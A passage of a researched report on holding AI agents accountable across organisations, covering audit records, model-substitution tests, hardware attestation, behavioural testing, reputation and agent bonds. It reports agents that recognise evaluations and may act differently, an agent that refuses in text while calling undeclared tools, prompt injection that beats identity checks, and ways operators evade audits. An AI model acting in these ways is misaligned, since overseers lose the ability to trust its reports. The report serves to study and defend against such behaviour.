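An independent service avoids that dependence, and Kühlewind and Birkholz write that their architecture's accountability properties require one. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the alternative they offer, in which agents exchange records directly, and which they say demands more trust. The independent service costs more and accumulates sensitive data about everyone's dealings. It can also record only the information that reaches it. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or with collusion among all the parties.

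For the medicine order, the most useful combination is probably a record from each side of every handover, registered promptly in a log that neither side runs. The distributor and supplier could still lie, but they would have to agree on the lie before either knew the order had gone wrong.

### Reaching a repeatable verdict

An investigator then has to turn the records into a finding. With ordinary software, they can often rerun the program on the same input and see whether it makes the same mistake. But a language model may answer differently each time, so the supplier's agent might well order hydralazine correctly when the investigator tests it. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026) describes the problem this creates for a neutral third party, who has to reach a verdict that others can repeat even though the behaviour itself can't be repeated.

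Mih wrote this July draft as a companion to Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, which gives the auditor a task without specifying how to do it. The draft's procedure leaves out the agent. The verdict can depend only on the exact bytes of the records, the definitions of the comparisons between them, a fixed version of the vocabularies they use, and a manifest. The manifest lists which records the case requires, who should supply them and how to combine the results. Two verifiers with the same inputs must reach the same results, and neither may consult a model.

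In Mih's worked example, an authorisation record contains the verdict "granted" and an action record contains the outcome "completed". The action record also contains the hash of the authorisation record. The verifier recomputes that hash, checks each record under the rules of its own format, and translates "granted" to "authorized" and "completed" to "executed" using a shared vocabulary. It then checks that both records name the same agent, and accepts the case only if every check succeeds.

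If the authorisation record contains "approved" instead, and the registered list has no entry for that word, the verifier must reject the case. Any reader could guess what "approved" means, but programs written by different companies might interpret it differently. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written implementations agreed on only a minority of a shared set of test cases. The draft gives no figures for the trial, but the result is believable, since small differences in how programs format numbers or empty fields change the hash. Mih wants test suites to include faulty records that a verifier must reject, because a program that accepted everything would pass a suite that contained only valid records.

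The method separates what a machine can check from what people have to decide. In the medicine order, somebody must first define the comparison, for example that the product code in R4 must match the one in R3. Any verifier can then detect the mismatch. People must also decide whether a substitute drug would have been acceptable in an emergency, and their decision can affect the result only if the parties make it an explicit rule beforehand. A signed acknowledgement proves only that the supplier received the order, not that the supplier agreed with it.

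Because the manifest affects the verdict, the ministry and the supplier might each prefer their own. Mih requires them to identify one controlling manifest and any signed verdict to include its hash, so that others know which rules the verifier applied. The draft leaves the manifest's format, the procedure for generating test cases and the full threat model to later versions, so no auditor could use it yet.

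### What MCP provides

The latest release of the Model Context Protocol, from 28 July 2026, makes records easier to link by fixing the names of three fields that carry trace information (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A trace that starts in a host application can now follow a tool call through the client and server to whatever the server calls next, even if different companies wrote the software. The proposal behind this change documents a convention that some developers already followed. It does not require anyone to send a trace identifier, sign a record or keep one.

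The release also deprecated MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source monitoring framework, or the standard error output of a local program. In a September 2026 analysis, *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe argues that MCP has improved control over access but lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is fair if "built-in" means mandatory, although the agreed field names are a start. OpenTelemetry helps engineers find faults in their own systems, and its traces normally go to a database the operator controls. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the underlying trace format would need additional fields for identity, delegation and authorisation.

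Other changes in the release leave more of the linking to developers. The release removed the session identifier that grouped a client's calls to a server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection during a request must also resend the request under a new identifier. If the ministry's agent loses its connection while calling a purchasing tool, an auditor could find two requests for 10,000 packs and need another identifier to establish that the ministry wanted only one.

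Better records do not appear imminent. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap listed audit trails as a problem for enterprises and predicted that most work on enterprise needs would arrive as optional extensions. By the next roadmap, five months later, the project had delivered mostly improvements to authorisation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The November update to the roadmap schedules the next release for 30 March 2027 and makes agent identity a priority, but it includes no deliverable for audit records. For now, an organisation that wants checkable records has to build them on top of MCP and persuade its counterparties to do the same.

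### Full records and confidentiality

A detailed audit record can expose confidential information. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format that different vendors could use to record an agent's entire conversation. The format covers user messages, model responses, tool calls and their results, system events and, where available, the model's written reasoning. A full record of the medicine order could expose the ministry's budget, the distributor's profit margin and the name of a supplier that the distributor would rather keep from its customer.

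Organisations have legal duties both to keep records and to limit what they keep. Birkholz and colleagues compared 11 legal and industry frameworks and found that all call for automatic event logging. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months to meet the most common threshold. But the records may contain personal data, and under privacy law organisations should keep no more of it than they need.

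Kühlewind and Birkholz mainly propose keeping the content out of the shared log. The distributor would register only a hash of each conversation, store the full conversation privately, and show it to an auditor if a dispute arose. The auditor could hash what the distributor supplied and compare the result with the registered hash. If the content has to accompany the record, the distributor could encrypt it so that only a particular auditor can read it.

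This works only if the distributor keeps the conversation. If it deletes the file, the hash still proves that something existed, but no one can use it to recover what was said. An outsider could also uncover a short record, such as the name of a medicine, by hashing the name of every licensed medicine and looking for a match. To prevent this, the distributor would have to add a long random value to the record before hashing it.

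Even a log that contains only hashes shows when somebody registered a record. Trace and parent identifiers that travel between companies reveal more, including the rough size of a workflow and who took part in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that companies already use similar data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance. They propose replacing the list of earlier participants at a company's boundary with a code that only that company can translate. The supplier would then not learn that the buyer was a health ministry. But an auditor would need the distributor's help to connect the supplier's records with the ministry's order, and the distributor may be the party under suspicion.

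### Tracing the wrong medicine

Suppose the ministry's auditor obtains all four records in the table. R1, R2 and R3 name hydralazine, but the request in R4 names hydroxyzine. The name therefore seems to have changed after the distributor's agent delegated the order and before the warehouse received it, which points to the supplier's agent. The auditor would also want to know why the warehouse released a drug that R3 did not authorise.

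However, R3 is only the distributor's account of what it requested. The supplier can challenge it by producing the message its agent received. If the distributor signed that message and it names hydroxyzine, R3 is false and the distributor is at fault. If the supplier has only an unsigned copy, which it could have edited, the auditor has to weigh one company's word against the other's. The early registration of R3 would then count in the distributor's favour, because the distributor could not have written the record in response to the complaint.

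Other mistakes would leave different records. If R4 named hydralazine but the boxes contained hydroxyzine, somebody probably picked up the wrong stock, and the ministry would need a barcode scan or a witness to confirm it. If the supplier and warehouse kept no records, the records would end at R3. The ministry would still learn that a supplier took part, which the two separate A2A tasks might never have revealed. Its next contract could require the distributor to use only suppliers that register their records, so that a missing record would itself be a breach.

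The records are least useful for finding the cause of the mistake, because the warehouse would receive the same request whether the supplier's model confused the two names or its harness attached the wrong product code.

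## Checking which model is running

Suppose the supplier's agent belongs to a named company, and a log that nobody can alter holds every message it sent. Suppose also that an engineer replaced the agent's model with a cheaper one the night before the ministry's order arrived. The agent kept its key, its certificate and its place in the registry, so its signatures still verify. The ministry could prove who sent the wrong order and when, but would be mistaken about which model produced it.

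Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested this kind of swap in a simulated federation of organisations whose agents dealt with one another. In 75 trials, they replaced an agent's approved model with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The agent's key and certificate stayed the same, so checks on them stopped none of the swaps, and the substitute did the job. A check that compared the running model with the approved one stopped all of them.

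Operators have commercial reasons to swap models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises a 405-billion-parameter Llama model and serves a 70-billion-parameter one. A provider could also serve a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and costs less to run, usually with a small loss of quality. Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely next words, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

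How well an outsider can detect such changes depends largely on whether they have access to the model's weights, evidence from the machine that runs it, or only the agent's answers.

### Testing the outputs alone

The simplest check is to ask the agent which model it runs on. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct details of their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. The check became much less accurate when the researchers instructed three non-Llama models to identify themselves as Llama.

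A statistical test compares many answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model. A two-sample test starts from the assumption that both sets of answers come from the same distribution, and asks whether the difference between them is too large to be chance. Cai and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

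MMD² = (average similarity between two trusted answers) + (average similarity between two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a trusted answer and a service answer)

The test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or part of one). If the service runs the advertised model, its answers should resemble the trusted answers about as closely as the trusted answers resemble each other, and MMD² should be close to zero. Because samples vary, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recalculates MMD² each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

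The test was poor at detecting quantisation. With smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but if the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that uses fewer queries and looks like ordinary traffic. For each of 100 prompts, the tester collects one answer from the service and 100 from the trusted copy. At every position in an answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens by probability. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains, so a more surprising answer scores higher. The tester then finds where the service's answer falls among the other 100. If b trusted answers score lower and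 e have the same score, its position is

r = (b + U × e) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores higher than 73 trusted answers and ties with none has r = 0.73. If the two models are identical, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 100 values should spread out evenly. A standard test (Cramér–von Mises) measures how far they depart from an even spread. If most values lay near 0.9, for example, the service would be producing text that the advertised model rarely writes.

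Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent between 0% and 100% of requests to a substitute model, and averaged the detection rate over that range. When the substitutes were 4-bit copies of three models, the new test averaged 39%, 59% and 64%, compared with 21%, 50% and 63% for MMD. Both tests failed on the 8-bit copies of two of the models. The new test did much better when the substitution changed the model's behaviour more. It averaged at least 86% when the provider had added hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, and it detected further training on harmful or harmless material after a single pass through 500 examples. The test could therefore help to detect undeclared training by the medicine supplier.

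A provider can defeat such tests by comparing each incoming prompt with known test questions, then sending matches to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The MMD experiments in Cai and colleagues used 25 random strings from Wikipedia in several languages, which few customers would send. Zhu and colleagues use real conversations and send each prompt only once, so their audit is harder to spot. But they have not tested it against a provider that knows the method and sends the genuine model any prompt likely to produce an unusual rank.

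An honest provider can also fail the MMD test. When Zhu and colleagues examined commercial services, the test flagged one service in every trial because it left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials. The ministry would have more trouble of this kind, because it can reach the supplier's model only through a harness that adds its own instructions and may reformat the answer. For a fair comparison, the trusted copy would need the same harness. The tester also needs the model's weights to run a trusted copy, so the test can't check the distributor's closed model.

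Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a test for hosted models whose providers agree to take part. Many services now show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. Before deployment, an auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words more often. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. The auditor counts the chosen words, C, and calculates

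Z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. If genuine summaries contain 42 of the words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 25 gives Z = −3.4, and the auditor has good reason to doubt the claim.

Zhang and colleagues report that the test reliably detects a change of model family or size with few false alarms. They count a quantised copy as the same model and acknowledge that heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The larger limitation is that the auditor tests only the summary, so a provider could use the enrolled model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the order, which determines what medicine the clinics receive.

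### Running the computation again

A tester who has the weights can rerun a request, but the result will often differ slightly even if the provider is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and this order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same Qwen model with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

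Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these small differences while removing the much larger ones that come from random choice. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit. Common sampling software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. For token i, the total is

zᵢ = logitᵢ + T × noiseᵢ

where the temperature, T, controls how much the noise matters. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise, and their totals should differ only through rounding.

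The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer through a trusted copy in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. The verifier then adds the noise and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked. The score at that position is

δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

The score is zero if the tokens match, as they do more than 98% of the time with an honest provider. Otherwise it measures how strongly the trusted copy favoured a different token. The verifier caps very large scores and averages all the scores over many tokens.

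Suppose the supplier's model is about to name the medicine, and each name is a single token. With T = 1, the trusted copy gives hydralazine a logit of 5.0 and hydroxyzine 4.2. The noise adds 0.1 to the first and 1.2 to the second. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the model picks hydroxyzine. If the supplier reports hydroxyzine, δ = 0, and the wrong drug passes the check because the declared model did choose it. If the supplier had reported hydralazine, δ would have been 0.3.

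Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated altered set-ups from honest ones. A verifier flags a batch of tokens if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more altered batches but also flags more honest ones. The curve plots the share of altered batches caught against the share of honest batches flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if they are no better than guessing. Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter version that considers only thresholds at which the verifier flags at most 1% of honest batches.

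For 4-bit quantisation, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when only the model's working memory was compressed to 8 bits. When the provider and verifier used different chips, the standard score did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in the largest model.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation at the same AUC. It compares the model's internal numbers, called activations, which contain much more information than the final choice of token. Sending all the activations would use a lot of bandwidth, so both sides use the same random matrix to compress them into a short fingerprint. The verifier then measures the distance between the two fingerprints. A valid fingerprint shows that somebody ran the correct model on the text, but not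 that the model wrote it. A provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and submit the resulting fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions when confidence matters most.

Verifiers would normally check a random sample of requests. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, works out how much a sample can prove. If a provider passes n random checks, then with 99% confidence its outputs depart from the declared model's on at most this share of requests:

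ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

Fifty checks lower the limit to about 9%, and 200 lower it to 2.3%. A supplier that used a different model for one order in a thousand would therefore probably pass, so large medicine orders need a separate check.

The provider also has to commit to the relevant settings. At a temperature of zero, the noise disappears, so anyone can already use Token-DiFR to spot-check a service that runs an open model. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model only when a customer asks for zero temperature. To check normal use, the verifier needs the seed and the provider's sampling procedure.

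The verifier also needs the original input. In Zhou's design, the sender signs it, so the supplier cannot later produce a different prompt to explain its answer. Zhou also proves that if nobody can verify one agent's model, the chain of verification breaks for every agent after it. Rerunning the supplier's model would show whether it processed the distributor's message correctly, but not whether the distributor's declared model wrote that message.

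Replay is also less dependable when the verifier cannot control the seed and the hardware. Zhou compared repeated outputs from nine models at seven providers. The average match ranged from 98.7% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. For prose, Zhou allows a pass mark as low as 10%, but outputs from different providers matched by 11.4% on average, so a substituted model could pass on this measure alone. Zhou combines it with three others.

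### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation lets an outsider check what a machine is running without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. An attester produces the evidence, a verifier compares it with approved values, and a relying party acts on the result. In the medicine order, these could be the supplier's server, an independent checking service and the ministry.

The supplier would run its model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that TEEs aim to give users privacy and correct computation on servers they do not control. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, and this hash is called the measurement. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs a report containing the number and the measurement, using a key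 that the chipmaker vouches for. The verifier checks the signature, uses the random number to confirm that the report is new, and looks up the measurement in a list of approved software. If all three checks pass, the ministry's agent places the order.

The ministry then has to trust the chipmaker instead of the supplier. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, this means trusting that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, kept its root keys safe and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. The protection reduces performance modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100 chip, protection reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one.

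The measurement does not always cover the model's weights. If the server loads them after it starts, a hash of the server's software does not identify them unless that software also hashes them and includes the result in the report. The verifier must then know which hash to expect. Anyone can calculate it for a published model, but for a closed model the developer or an auditor has to supply it. The measurement also leaves out everything that runs outside the TEE. If the supplier's harness runs on an ordinary machine, it can change a product code after the attested model has finished.

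Zhou's certificate names the agent's model and includes a single hash covering the version, code and permissions of every tool the agent has. The system recalculates this hash before it grants access and refuses the agent if anything has changed, so the supplier could not add a payment tool undetected under an old certificate. For closed-source tools, however, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change the underlying code without anyone noticing. Zhou also describes a signature scheme that would let the supplier prove that its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it uses.

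Nguyen and Husain include an agent's approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) in its identity token. Their released software requires each request to carry a signed report of what is running now, which the receiving organisation compares with the token. In their simulation, this kind of check stopped every attempt to tamper with the system prompt, while relying on the model to refuse stopped 27%. But the simulation measured and compared the values in a single process, so it did not test whether an operator could lie. In a real deployment, the agent's own host writes the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it. Hardware attestation is supposed to prevent this, provided the hardware keeps its keys secret.

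### Physical and software attacks

Since 2025, researchers have shown several ways to extract those keys. Server processors encrypt a TEE's memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major cause of two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In TEE.fail, the attacker fits a small device between a memory module and its slot, watches the encrypted traffic and uses the repetitions to work out secrets. Battering RAM uses a device that makes several addresses lead to one memory location. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM and a related attack called WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5 and affects the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

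The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers wrote on an information site that they had extracted attestation keys from some fully updated machines. With these keys, they could defeat NVIDIA's attestation, which relies on the Intel and AMD systems, and run AI workloads without any protection. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they also forged an Intel attestation that contained nonsensical measurements but still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A supplier with such a key could run any model while attesting that it was running the approved one.

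Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system. This is an obstacle for an intruder but not for a supplier that owns the server, because the supplier already controls the operating system.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel plans none either. According to the forum post, Intel says a processor microcode update cannot fix the encryption, and *TEE Anchor* also states that a fix requires new hardware. The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears the cloud company's software or other tenants. It is less reassuring to the ministry, which may want to check the same company that has physical access to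 the supplier's server.

*TEE Anchor* points out that physical attacks are harder in a guarded data centre, so the ministry could require the supplier to run its agent with a large cloud company that neither of them controls. But some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) demonstrates one on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It uses a firmware flaw to run code on the chip's security processor, then extracts the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key. NVIDIA's system is also hard for outsiders to assess because parts of it are proprietary and undocumented (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

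### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would remove the need to trust either a chip or an auditor with the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, so in principle the distributor could prove that it used a particular closed model while the developer kept the weights secret.

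The difficulty is that proofs take a long time to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove each token from LLaMA-2-7B. At that rate, proving a 100-token order confirmation would take about three days. Another system, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds to prove each pass through LLaMA-2-13B, or more than 18 days for 2,000 tokens. Both models are small and old by current standards, and proving time rises with model size.

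Zhou reports a much lower figure for a different system, about 120 seconds per interaction, but does not say how large a model it covers. Newer methods may be faster, but they would have to improve enormously before a distributor could prove every order. Even a fast proof would cover only the committed weights, and somebody would still have to confirm that these belong to the model the distributor advertised.

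### Who can check open and closed models

If a model's weights are public, the ministry can rerun it or have a university or rival supplier do so. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this costs a few dollars per million tokens. The verifier can check a finished answer several times faster than the provider could generate it, because the trusted copy of the model processes all the tokens at once.

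However, the supplier has altered its model, so the published file would give different results. To make a check possible, the supplier would have to register a hash of its altered weights before taking the order and give an auditor the file if a dispute arose. The auditor could then confirm that the file matched the hash. The alteration need not count against the supplier, because the check only tests whether it ran the version it declared. The check depends on the supplier's cooperation, and an operator of an open-weight model may refuse.

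The ministry cannot rerun the distributor's closed model. The developer could, but its reputation might depend on the result. The better options are an independent auditor who gets access to the weights from the developer under a confidentiality agreement, or hardware that can attest to a hash the auditor has approved. Both options still require the ministry to trust someone who has seen more than it has.

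### Finding the cause of the wrong medicine

The records from the medicine order could not show whether the supplier's model or its harness introduced the wrong name. If the supplier registered its weights and kept the seed and settings, an auditor can run the registered model on the distributor's signed message and the supplier's own instructions.

If the model produces hydroxyzine again, the declared model probably made the mistake. If it strongly favours hydralazine, the wrong name came from a different model or from a harness that changed the text afterwards. Attestation covering both the model and the harness would help the auditor tell which. If the totals for the two names are almost equal, rounding could have decided the outcome, and the test is weak evidence. The order is also too short to reveal slight quantisation, but a large gap at the drug's name would be hard to explain as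 rounding.

The supplier might therefore prove that it ran the model it had promised, and the clinics would still have the wrong medicine. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". In Nguyen and Husain's experiments, all the checks on keys, certificates, models, tools and permissions together stopped 52% of attacks that hid instructions in the data an agent read, compared with 51% when there were no checks. The approved model, running with its approved tools and instructions, still often did what the attacker wanted. Only tests of behaviour could show whether the supplier's model was fit to order medicines.

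## Judging conduct and holding money against harm

The ministry could test the supplier's agent before relying on it, check the orders and confirmations that pass between the two organisations, and require the supplier to pay a deposit that it loses if it breaks a promise. This treats the agent as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, so the ministry doesn't need to ask which model the supplier runs or have access to its weights. It can therefore apply the same rules to the distributor's closed model and the supplier's altered open one. It can also catch mistakes by an approved model, which attestation would miss. In practice, most versions need some cooperation from the operator, because an agent's replies show only part of what it did.

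### Testing an agent against its card

An agent card lists an agent's skills, but someone may not have checked them. In *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the software company Red Hat describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that generates test requests from the card. For a weather agent, a question about today's weather in Paris falls within the card, and a request to schedule a meeting falls outside it. AgentTrust also sends near misses, such as a question about how much snow Boston had last winter, which is about weather but requires historical data that the card doesn't cover. Red Hat found that violations clustered around these near misses.

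A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the operator shares its tool records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. It halves a reply's score if the agent used a declared tool on a request outside its card. If the agent calls an undeclared tool even once, its whole trust score falls to zero. A reply scores zero if the agent should have looked something up but answered from memory, for example by describing Tokyo's usual climate instead of today's weather.

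The tool records matter because an agent can act on a request and then politely refuse it. In one of Red Hat's examples, the agent replies that it can only help with the weather, but its records show that it called tools not listed on its card. A tester who saw only the text would give that reply a high score. The ministry would also see only the text unless the supplier agreed to share its records.

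Red Hat acknowledges that the model scoring the replies may share the tested agent's weaknesses, and that an agent could learn to write replies that score well. AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, and Red Hat gives no error rates for it. The ministry would need to add its own tests, because an agent can do only what its card lists and still do it badly. For example, ordering hydroxyzine instead of hydralazine is a mistake in a task that the supplier's card presumably lists.

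### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that passes these tests may still behave differently with a real customer. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model in each closed family did best, and the four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

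These models were answering a direct question, so the results do not show that they would notice a test unprompted or change their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group of researchers changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Another group found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A model that does not mention a test may still have detected it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in the six models examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the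 evaluation.

The operator's instructions may also affect how an agent responds to being tested. In a small trial described in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character that commented most on being tested had been told to be wary of exploitation. The researchers ran each test only once per character, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to test the supplier's agent as configured and not rely on the developer's results for the original model. An operator could also cheat by sending suspected tests to a better model.

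The best response is to make the tests part of ordinary business. The ministry could place small real orders, or larger ones that it cancels before shipment. Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation periods for high-value commitments so that parties can undo bad agreements, and the same periods would make realistic tests affordable. But a modest number of tests can't rule out rare mistakes. An agent that confuses the two drugs once in every 100 orders has about a 60% chance of getting 50 test orders right (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

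### Reputation from shared evidence

No single buyer can run thousands of tests, but many buyers could pool their experience. ERC-8004, a protocol for public blockchains, lets anyone register an agent and others rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May. By then it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

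The ratings were almost useless as evidence of good conduct. About 99% came with no proof that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and some entered revenue in dollars in the same field. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, appeared to belong to coordinated groups of fake identities, known as Sybils. Xiong and colleagues identified these groups mainly by finding reviewers' accounts that received their first funds from the same source. This evidence is indirect, since unrelated people can share a source, but many of the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels.

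Manipulation was also very cheap. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach an average of τ is

k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect ratings to reach 90. At the median cost on the cheapest blockchain, $0.0027 per rating, this would cost less than three cents. Because the protocol does not enforce a maximum, one extreme negative rating could also reduce an agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even if it had more than 1,500 honest ratings.

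Reputation scores are harder to manipulate when they are based on better evidence. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a system from Kroehl's own company. Both sides sign a record of each interaction, and a registry calculates a trust score from these records. Strangers therefore can't review an agent they have never dealt with, but one person could still control both sides. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead, and rates a provider by how well it connects to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulations with 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard recommendation method. The data covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each, so a good record in this market is weak evidence of how a supplier would handle a $35,000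 order.

*AgentValve* (2026) also builds on existing trust, but limits the amount of money at risk. Suppose the ministry trusts the distributor with up to $40,000, and the distributor trusts a new supplier with up to $5,000. If the supplier then creates 1,000 fake agents that nobody else trusts, the ministry's total exposure to them is still $5,000.

A genuine reputation can also tempt its owner to cheat. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an operator that can either keep earning fees or take its customers' money and start again under a new name. If quality costs nothing and tying up a stake is free, cheating brings in more money immediately when

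(θ − s) × v − R > f × v

Here, v is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent, θ is the share of v it could take, f is its fee as a share of v, s is the share of v it must put up as a stake and would lose by cheating, and R is the cost of starting again. Suppose v is $100,000, θ is 40%, f is 5% and R is $5,000. Without a stake, the operator gains $35,000 by cheating and $5,000 by staying honest. With a stake of 30%, it gains $5,000 either way. Cheating would also lose it future business, so a smaller stake might be enough, but that loss deters less if the operator can quickly rebuild its reputation under a new name. An agent ID bound to a legal person makes this harder, though the owner might register another company.

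### A deposit behind each promise

A stake of this kind is a bond. The operator puts up its own money and loses it if it breaks a promise. With insurance, a third party pays for the loss in return for a premium. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) combines the two. The customer's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator has checked the work. An underwriter covers specified failures but may first require the operator to lock up collateral. If the agent makes an unauthorised transfer, for example, the operator may lose the collateral and the customer can claim compensation from the underwriter.

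Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built and tested a system that is closer to a bond than to insurance. The company providing the agent registers a promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "send email only to addresses on this list". It also sets a fixed payout for a violation and deposits a reserve in a blockchain contract. The contract stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the provider cannot change them later without detection.

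While the agent works, recording software in its harness logs each tool call and sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the log. The provider keeps the full log. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim with a small deposit, which discourages unfounded claims. The provider then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, which checks it against the fingerprints and decides whether the agent broke the rule. If the log is missing or altered, the customer wins. In one trial, the provider deleted a forbidden action from the log before registering it on the blockchain, and the claim succeeded only with the customer's signed fingerprint.

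The verifier never examines the model, so the system works with both open and closed models. However, it depends on the provider installing the recording software correctly and on the logged calls being accurate. A provider could defeat the system by tampering with its own harness, and the system cannot follow a task to another agent that lacks the software. Recording takes less than a tenth of a second per tool call and costs less than one cent per session.

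Hua and colleagues tested how well the rules caught violations on three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains hidden instructions meant to trick agents, τ³-bench simulates airline and retail customer service, and ClawsBench contains office tasks. They also modified the harnesses for the last two to record more information in a structured form, such as the customer's approval of an exact action.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with violations | Caught, original harness | Caught, modified harness | False alarms in clean runs (original; modified) |
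|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not modified | 7 of 97 |
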